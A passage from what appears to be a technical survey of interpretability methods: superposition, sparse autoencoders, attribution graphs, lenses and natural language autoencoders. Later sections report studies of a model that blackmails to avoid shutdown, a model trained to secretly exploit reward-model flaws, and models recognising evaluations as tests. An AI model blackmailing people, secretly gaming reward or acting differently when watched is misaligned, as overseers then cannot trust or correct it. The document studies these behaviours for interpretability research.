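Numbers are one exception. Suppose a model places the last digit $n$ of a number on a circle, at $(\cos 36^\circ n,\ \sin 36^\circ n)$. Then 9 and 0 are neighbours, and adding 3 is a rotation by 108 degrees, which is convenient for arithmetic. But no single direction measures the digit. Along the first coordinate, 1 and 9 both have the value 0.81. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found small subspaces for a number's size and for its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these subspaces preserved much of the model's ability to add. Ameisen and colleagues also found features for numbers that start with particular digits,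 and these features don't fit the circular pattern.

Other concepts may lie along a curve. If a model represented temperatures this way, one direction could still separate hot from cold, but adding a large multiple of that direction to a temperature's vector would produce a vector that matches no temperature.

### Why neurons respond to unrelated things

Single neurons would be more convenient units than arbitrary directions because researchers wouldn't have to search for them. However, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposes that this happens because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share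 neurons.

We can see how it works with three features in two dimensions. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of the three feature vectors is −0.5. To read feature $j$, the model computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h\cdot v_j)$. If only the first feature is active, $h=v_1$ and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to 0, so the reading is exact. If the first two features are active together, $h=v_1+v_2$, and each reads as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and all three readings are 0.

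Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three features is independently active on 1% of inputs, 99% of the inputs that activate any feature activate only one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share falls to 43%. The example also produces polysemantic neurons if the two coordinates are neurons. The first neuron then has the value 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two.

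A space with more dimensions has room for many more directions that are almost at right angles to each other. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.04 in size. If twenty other features are active and their effects combine at random, they would shift the reading of one feature by about 0.16. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests viewing a network that stores features this way as a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron represents a single concept.

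*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that in small networks trained on artificial data, the most important features get their own dimensions, others share dimensions, and the least important may not be represented at all. In language models, early layers seem to store many features in superposition, while middle layers have some neurons dedicated to high-level features.

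Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though, because they can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features (Lecomte and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues). For example, the random weights at the start of training can assign two features to the same neuron by chance. Superposition is the usual justification for sparse autoencoders, but it remains a hypothesis about large language models.

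### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. They can attach it to the residual stream, the neurons, or the output of an attention or feed-forward block. The SAE first computes a strength $z_j$ for each of its features, and then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions $d_j$:

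$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(hW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more directions than the model's activation space has dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

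The usual loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal L = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that the SAE reconstructs each vector from few features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The directions normally have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by halving every $z_j$ and doubling every $d_j$, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

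The penalty also distorts the strengths. If a vector is exactly $a\,d$ for a single feature, the loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, a feature with a true strength of 1 gets a strength of 0.9. This effect, called shrinkage, is one reason researchers have proposed other designs.

| Variant | How it chooses active features | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
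| Gated | one computation decides whether a feature is active, another how strongly | shrinkage |
| JumpReLU | keeps a feature at full strength if it exceeds its own learned threshold | removing weak false activations without weakening strong ones |
| TopK | keeps the *k* strongest | shrinkage and the need to tune $\lambda$ |
| BatchTopK | keeps *k* per token on average | some tokens need more features than others |
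| Matryoshka | makes small subsets of the dictionary rebuild the vector without the rest | specific features displacing general ones |

Suppose three features have strengths of 3, 0.4 and 0.2 before this step. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 gives 3, 0.4 and 0. TopK with $k=1$ gives 3, 0 and 0. Subtracting 0.3 from each strength before an ordinary ReLU would also remove the weakest feature, but it would reduce the others to 2.7 and 0.1.

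Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU gave the best reconstructions at a given sparsity but needs the most tuning. They add that better reconstructions don't reliably improve results on practical tasks.

### How researchers score an SAE

The simplest scores compare sparsity with accuracy. L0, the average number of active features per token, measures sparsity. Accuracy is often measured by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average vector.

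To test whether the missing part matters, researchers insert the reconstruction into the model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If the model's loss is 3 normally, 3.4 with the reconstruction and 11 with a zero vector, the SAE recovers (11 − 3.4)/(11 − 3) = 95% of the loss. This sounds better than it is, because a rise of 0.4 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by a third.

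Researchers use automated descriptions to test whether features make sense to people. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description of the feature. A separate instance of GPT-4o mini then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the feature. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

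Causal tests check whether changing features has the expected effect on the output. In one test, researchers set some of the features active on "Paris" to their values on "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

### Features in production models

Researchers first applied SAEs to small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model. The largest of their three SAEs had 34 million features, according to a third-party summary, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. Anthropic reports features for cities, people, chemical elements, fields of science and function calls in computer code. Many responded to the same thing in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained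 without labels linking these inputs.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public try a version of the model with this feature turned up, and the model brought up the bridge even in answers to unrelated questions. This is good evidence that the direction affects the output, but the feature's name may be too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post that otherwise praises the work, objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge and that the name fits only the strong ones.

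### Are these the model's own features?

The loss rewards a sparse reconstruction, which can use different features from the ones the model uses. In the two-dimensional example, $v_1+v_2$ equals $-v_3$, which also has length 1. If the first two features often occur together, an SAE can add a direction for their sum. It then represents the pair with one feature of strength 1 instead of two features of strength 1 each, which halves the sparsity penalty, even though we built the vector from two separate features.

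Related problems occur in practice. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that fails to activate on "short", because a feature for the word "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Larger dictionaries also split features into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, and found that its features became less general as the dictionary grew. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

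Two dictionaries trained on the same data with the same design but different random starts often share fewer than half of their features, as Barez and colleagues report. Frequent features with a clear meaning are more likely to recur than rare ones. In a badly tuned SAE, 10% to 50% of the features may be dead, meaning they almost never activate.

No one knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial vectors from features they had chosen. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 20 were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. All four SAE designs they tested explained 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK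 recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those of a real model.

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose learned directions had to stay close to a random starting point, with a cosine of at least 0.8. The restricted SAEs did nearly as well:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random start |
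|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying texts with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The SAEs could still learn a good deal under this restriction. A vector that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, and in 2,304 dimensions almost every direction is close to a right angle. When the directions stayed completely random, the explained variance of one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Another design's score for causal edits fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6, but its accuracy at classifying texts with a single feature didn't fall in one comparison. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

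Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find readable features even in an untrained model. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. SAEs can probably do this because even a random network gives similar texts similar vectors, so an SAE can pick up patterns in the text. A clear description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it. SAE features have also done poorly in practical comparisons, including the circuit benchmark and the tests against ordinary probes.

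Supporters can reply that many of these results concern the tests rather than the method. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues concede that such features are imperfect but find them interpretable enough for building circuits. By their measures, transcoder features were clearly more interpretable than the model's own neurons, even when the team counted only strong neuron activations.

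The more cautious view in 2026 is that a dictionary is one approximate way to divide up a representation, and that other ways may be equally valid. Barez and colleagues recommend describing SAE features in these terms and testing each important one by intervention. They also describe attempts to fine-tune the model together with an SAE whose directions must be at right angles to one another, so that each vector has only one decomposition. Researchers still use the features as units. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, for example, Deng and Jin study which of 16,384 features per layer are active together in two small Gemma 3 models.

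### From features to computation

An SAE describes a vector but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead learns to imitate a feed-forward block. It reads the block's input $x$ and predicts its output:

$$z = g(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x)\approx zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

This has the same form as the feed-forward block, but with many more neurons, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an input direction and an output direction, so we can calculate how strongly one feature would activate another in a later layer.

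Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. A feature still reads from one layer, but it can contribute to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in that layer and all later ones:

$$\mathrm{FFN}^{\ell} \approx \sum_{k\le\ell} z^{k}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}$$

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than ordinary transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer. The shorter explanation may be wrong if the model strengthens the signal step by step.

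Cross-layer transcoders are also large. According to a formula from Barez and colleagues, one with 32 features per dimension for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would have about 64 billion weights, while the model itself has between two and three billion. Training one for Gemma 2 9B took an estimated 3,844 GPU-hours.

### A graph for one prompt

If we replace every feed-forward block with the transcoder's prediction of its output, we get a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested theirs on an 18-layer model, using prompts where the original model had predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's most likely token matched the original's in only 50% of cases, partly because errors build up from layer to layer.

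To study one prompt, they therefore correct the replacement model. They keep the attention weights and normalisation scales from the original run and add back whatever the transcoder missed at each position and layer. These corrections guarantee that the model gives exactly the original output, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

With these values fixed, the input to each feature, before its threshold, is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph has nodes for active features, input tokens, output logits and errors. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the value

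$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Error nodes stand for what the transcoder missed. They affect later nodes, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They scale the sizes of the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, then multiply the scaled sizes along each path to the output and add up the results for all paths. The calculation is the same as for attribution through a reasoning trace, except that error nodes now receive some of the influence. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

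*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas.

They grouped related features by hand, and the resulting graph shows both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features then raise the logit of "Austin". The other route is a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin".

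The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on that model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

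The swap is the strongest of these tests because it should change the output to a specific new answer. The suppression tests are cruder because they set features to negative values that never occur in an ordinary run. Swapping in a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, so the route may be partly specific to states.

Other models seem to work similarly. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, again by interpreting graphs by hand, and presents a way to automate the interpretation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used the Dallas prompt with Gemma 2 2B and a public set of about 2.5 million features. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* lets anyone build and test such graphs for models with trained transcoders.

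### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the rest is in the error nodes. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. The error can be much larger on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

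Pruning the graph leaves out more. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues measured what share of the input to the important nodes came from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors. This completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default of 55 and 0.58 with 27. The simplified diagrams in their papers contain even less, and the researchers deliberately did not score them.

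A more basic gap is that the method takes the attention weights as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show that a head attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, though the analysis of induction heads had already explained this. When the model picks answer B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces "B" to the letter in the prompt but not to the reason that answer is correct.

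The graphs also include only active features, so they miss cases where the answer depends on a feature being suppressed, as can happen when the model recognises a name. Researchers can add inactive features by hand, but they must first guess which ones matter.

Finally, the corrected replacement model can give the right output for the wrong reasons. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by making the same changes to the replacement and original models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features from the original model. These estimates are good enough for choosing what to test, but not for predicting the result without running the test.

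## Can a representation be translated into words?

Some methods turn a representation directly into words, whereas a probe tests for a property chosen in advance and a sparse autoencoder returns features that someone still has to name. The simplest of these methods multiply the representation by a matrix the model already contains and produce a ranked list of tokens. The most elaborate train a second language model to describe the representation in sentences. Sentences can express much more than a list, but they can also contain things the second model made up.

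### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{norm}(h)\,W_U)$$

Barez and colleagues credit the logit lens to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous author writing in 2020. Lv and colleagues used it in their experiment on capitals. The table for the toy model's forward pass was also a logit lens, with logits of 4 for "Paris", 3 for "the" and 1 for "Rome" after the head's output.

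These are the logits the model would produce if its remaining layers added nothing. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the model, because the sum still includes what earlier blocks wrote. It works less well when later blocks move information into other directions. In the toy model, the neuron reads the second coordinate and adds to the first, which raises "Rome" above "the" in the final output. The logit lens ranks "the" above "Rome" because it leaves out the neuron's contribution.

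In large models, this problem is worst in the early layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared several lenses on a prompt that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red", through the intermediate step "Mars". The logit lens found both words in the upper layers, but before 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments like "vah" and "valea". As with a probe, even a sensible readout doesn't show that later layers use the information. Some decoding methods contrast the readouts of different layers to reduce hallucinations, a use covered later.

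Researchers also read weights this way. Geva and colleagues did it with the value vectors of feed-forward neurons, and others have since used it to label SAE features and check steering vectors. For an attention head, we can multiply the embedding matrix $W_E$, the head's output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get the table $W_EW_{OV}W_U$. Each entry is how much full attention to one token would directly raise the logit of another. In the toy model, the row for "France" has 4 for "Paris", 0 for "Rome" and 4 for "the". We don't need a prompt to compute this table, but it leaves out what other layers do to the vector before and after the head.

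### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, by Belrose and colleagues, learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big((hA_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

Training adjusts the two so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible, measured by KL divergence. The readout is then a good guess at the output from the information in a middle layer, but it is often a poor guide to what the model has computed by that layer. If the vector already indicates what kind of token will come next, the lens can match the output well by giving the most likely token of that kind. On the Mars prompt, it gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards and never ranked "Mars" first.

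Gurnee and colleagues also found that the learned matrix had almost no effect in roughly the first third of the model. When they removed the constant $b_\ell$, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readouts as the logit lens. Its better predictions in those layers therefore came from $b_\ell$, a vector that is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, measures how a representation tends to affect what the model writes, at the current position or later. A small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final-layer vector at that position and, through attention, at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

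$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(hJ_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The toy model shows what the correction does. Its neuron, when active, adds the second coordinate to the first. Suppose it is active on half of the texts, and ignore later positions. Then

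$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the vector after the head, $(1,3)$, becomes $(2.5,3)$. The logits are now 5.5 for "Paris", 2.5 for "Rome" and 3 for "the". "Rome" rises from 1 to 2.5 because the lens takes the neuron into account. It stays below its final value of 4 because the average includes texts on which the neuron is inactive.

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian across prompts to isolate a vector's general tendency to make the model say a word. The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes this tendency with the particular way the model uses the vector in that context. Averaging over ten prompts was already enough to beat the other two lenses.

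A word can therefore rank high in this readout when the model isn't about to say it. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence containing the word "crookedly". Partway through that word, "orange" was the top readout across a range of layers, and only the last few layers switched to the actual next token, "edly".

Through most of the model, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, and the tuned lens was the best. The order reversed when the researchers looked for known intermediate steps that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens came first on all six kinds of prompts they used, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a substantial lead on the other four.

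### Swapping, injecting and removing words

To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, Gurnee and colleagues intervened on it. Each token has a lens vector, its column of $J_\ell W_U$. To swap "spider" for "ant", they wrote the part of $h$ in the plane of the two lens vectors as $c_s v_s + c_a v_a$ and exchanged the coefficients:

$$\tilde h = h + (c_a - c_s)(v_s - v_a)$$

The model normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the unspoken step, "spider", was swapped out, it answered "6". On 50 such two-step prompts, swapping the unspoken step produced the matching answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

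The researchers also swapped the vectors of the answers themselves, to check whether the first swap had worked only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8". If it had, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate step took effect a median of about 17% earlier.

Another test built representations of concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over suitable prompts. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each as a sum of at most 25 lens vectors, then swapped either this sum or the remainder. The sum accounted for only 6% to 15% of the variance. In one task, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among the top five outputs. In the other, the model had to answer a two-step question, and a swap succeeded if the new answer was the top output.

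| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two words | 88% | 60% |
| The sum of lens vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows a test of whether the remainder works by causing later layers to write the concept back in a form the lens can read. It seems to work mostly this way, because holding fixed the coordinates that the lens reads removed nearly all of the remainder's effect.

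A word can appear in the readout even when the model doesn't use it for the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each with several tasks. For a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked for the language, and changed it from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for an author. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks.

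In the injection experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added a word's lens vector to its activations on the user's message. When they injected "lightning", the model named it at the point in its reply where it had to report the thought, but not earlier. The model reported 54% of the injected concepts with all attention heads active, and 9% when the researchers silenced the 1% of heads best suited to passing lens vectors between positions. Silencing random heads did not reduce the reporting rate.

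Finally, they removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. Over the widest range of layers, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. The removal hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it then had less to keep in its activations.

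A more targeted removal, of the vectors for words like "fake" and "fictional", changed the model's behaviour in a safety test where it can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

Barez and colleagues think the logit and tuned lenses largely lack this usefulness for interventions. That is too strong, since Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that used directions from the logit lens to change a model's answers. In their own comparison, logit-lens swaps also worked, though less often than Jacobian ones.

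### Where the Jacobian lens stops working

The readouts are informative from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. In later layers, they mostly show the next token. Readouts from earlier layers are largely noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it.

Each lens vector also stands for a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to put them together. The readout doesn't show how its words are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from several different thoughts. At some positions, the researchers couldn't make sense of the top tokens.

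A swap can also fail. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged countries, months, animals or number words in 16 kinds of questions. Of 192 swaps, 76 gave the intended answer, and 101 did at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present in the readout. The model may represent small numbers in a form that doesn't match their tokens, or calculate with them in a way the lens doesn't detect.

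Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic researchers studying Anthropic's models. The researchers have released their code, and readouts for open models are available online, so others can check how far the results generalise.

### Letting the model finish the sentence

Patchscopes uses the language model to translate a vector into words, by inserting the vector into a second prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". Each example in this prompt repeats a word or number, so when the vector is inserted at the question mark, the model should continue the pattern by naming what the vector represents.

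We can use a different prompt to ask about a particular attribute. If we insert the vector for "United Kingdom" into a prompt about largest cities, the model should answer "London". That answer would show that the vector identifies the country, but not that it already encoded London, because the model could have retrieved the city during the second run.

Patchscopes needs no training, and its answers can be longer than one token. But an ordinary language model was never trained to interpret vectors taken from elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn that inserting one can put the model into an unusual state, which may distort or lose part of what the vector encodes.

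LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains one language model to answer questions about vectors taken from another, the target model. Each training example consists of a vector, a question and an answer. The researchers give the target model an instruction, such as to show triumphant hubris in its next reply, and save a vector from that run. They then train the first model to use only that vector to answer a question about how the target model will respond. Another language model writes the instructions, questions and answers.

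If the training data has too little variety, the second model can learn superficial links between vectors and answers. Two successors, Activation Oracles and Predictive Concept Decoders, use more diverse training data. With all these methods, researchers need to know what a vector encodes before they can train on it, and they know this only in fairly artificial cases.

### Natural language autoencoders

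Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for such answers. One model, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation into a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{h}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim V(h)}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

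A sparse autoencoder has a similar objective but encodes the vector as a list of features instead of text. The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ comes from. The verbaliser receives the vector in place of a token's embedding.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because it outputs discrete words and gradients can't pass through them. It writes several descriptions and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction.

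This objective does not require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from this style.

The reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance after the first stage and 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning. Because 20% to 40% is still unexplained, a description can leave out something the vector encodes. The method also takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, and describing one vector requires generating hundreds of tokens.

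Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew what a vector should encode. Scores rose during training for three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, one classification score went from 83% to 86%. These tasks can't show that the method reveals anything special, because a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

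The method has been more useful for suggesting hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated answers, and they later found them.

But the descriptions also contained many false claims about the input, and the rate of these claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a text about Korean history, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true.

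### Where does a description come from?

Any model that describes activations might draw on its own knowledge. It could guess the original text from the activations, then explain that text as any reader would. The resulting description can be accurate about the text and still reveal little about what the target model was computing. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and widespread in existing methods.

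A question makes guessing easier because it suggests what kind of answer to give. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues further trained several versions of their verbaliser to answer questions, using data from Pan and colleagues. These versions did better than models that had not first been trained to describe activations. But first training a model on the simpler task of reproducing the tokens before the activation often worked about as well. Rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, one model produced a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names.

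The autoencoder's verbaliser writes free descriptions from a single vector, without a question or the whole text to draw on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this makes it less able to add its own inferences. They also used several more direct checks.

Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relies on the descriptions' ordinary meaning rather than on a private code the two models developed in the choice or order of words.

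On average, removing a true claim about the input worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

Editing a description can change what the model writes. When Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd.

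This edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment reduces that worry. The model had to give an odd number, but a note in its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the original behaviour was brittle and that they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

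Researchers can't directly observe whether a model represents its situation as a test, but they can make this more or less likely and check whether the descriptions of its representations change accordingly. On six evaluations, steering Opus 4.6 towards the idea of being tested made the descriptions mention tests more often, and steering it away made them mention tests less often. When researchers rewrote prompts to look more realistic, the descriptions mentioned tests equally often or less often on all eleven evaluations they tried, though some differences were within the noise.

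In ordinary coding sessions, the descriptions suggested awareness of a test in 4% of cases. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested. These figures are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the descriptions missed suspicions the model had stated openly, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

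Descriptions of a model's representations can be checked against another method. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question.

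A test on a deliberately misaligned model shows how hard it is to rule out that a description comes from the verbaliser's weights rather than the activation. Researchers had trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and taught it to exploit those flaws secretly. The descriptions sometimes named a fictional Oxford study from the documents, which were not in the autoencoder's training data. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained that information. Verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned specific flaws but not reward models. This suggests that the activation influences what the verbaliser writes, although it may partly work as a cue for information already in the verbaliser's weights.

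## How does a model recall a fact?

Research on factual recall mostly uses prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown". These prompts name a subject (the Space Needle) and a relation (being in a city), and leave out the attribute, "Seattle". The subject and the relation occupy different tokens, so researchers can trace how information from each reaches the answer and read out what the model adds to the subject's representation along the way. They usually keep only prompts that the model completes correctly, so the results don't cover unfamiliar subjects.

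### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They applied it to 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Causal tracing uses the usual three runs of activation patching, with noise as the corruption:

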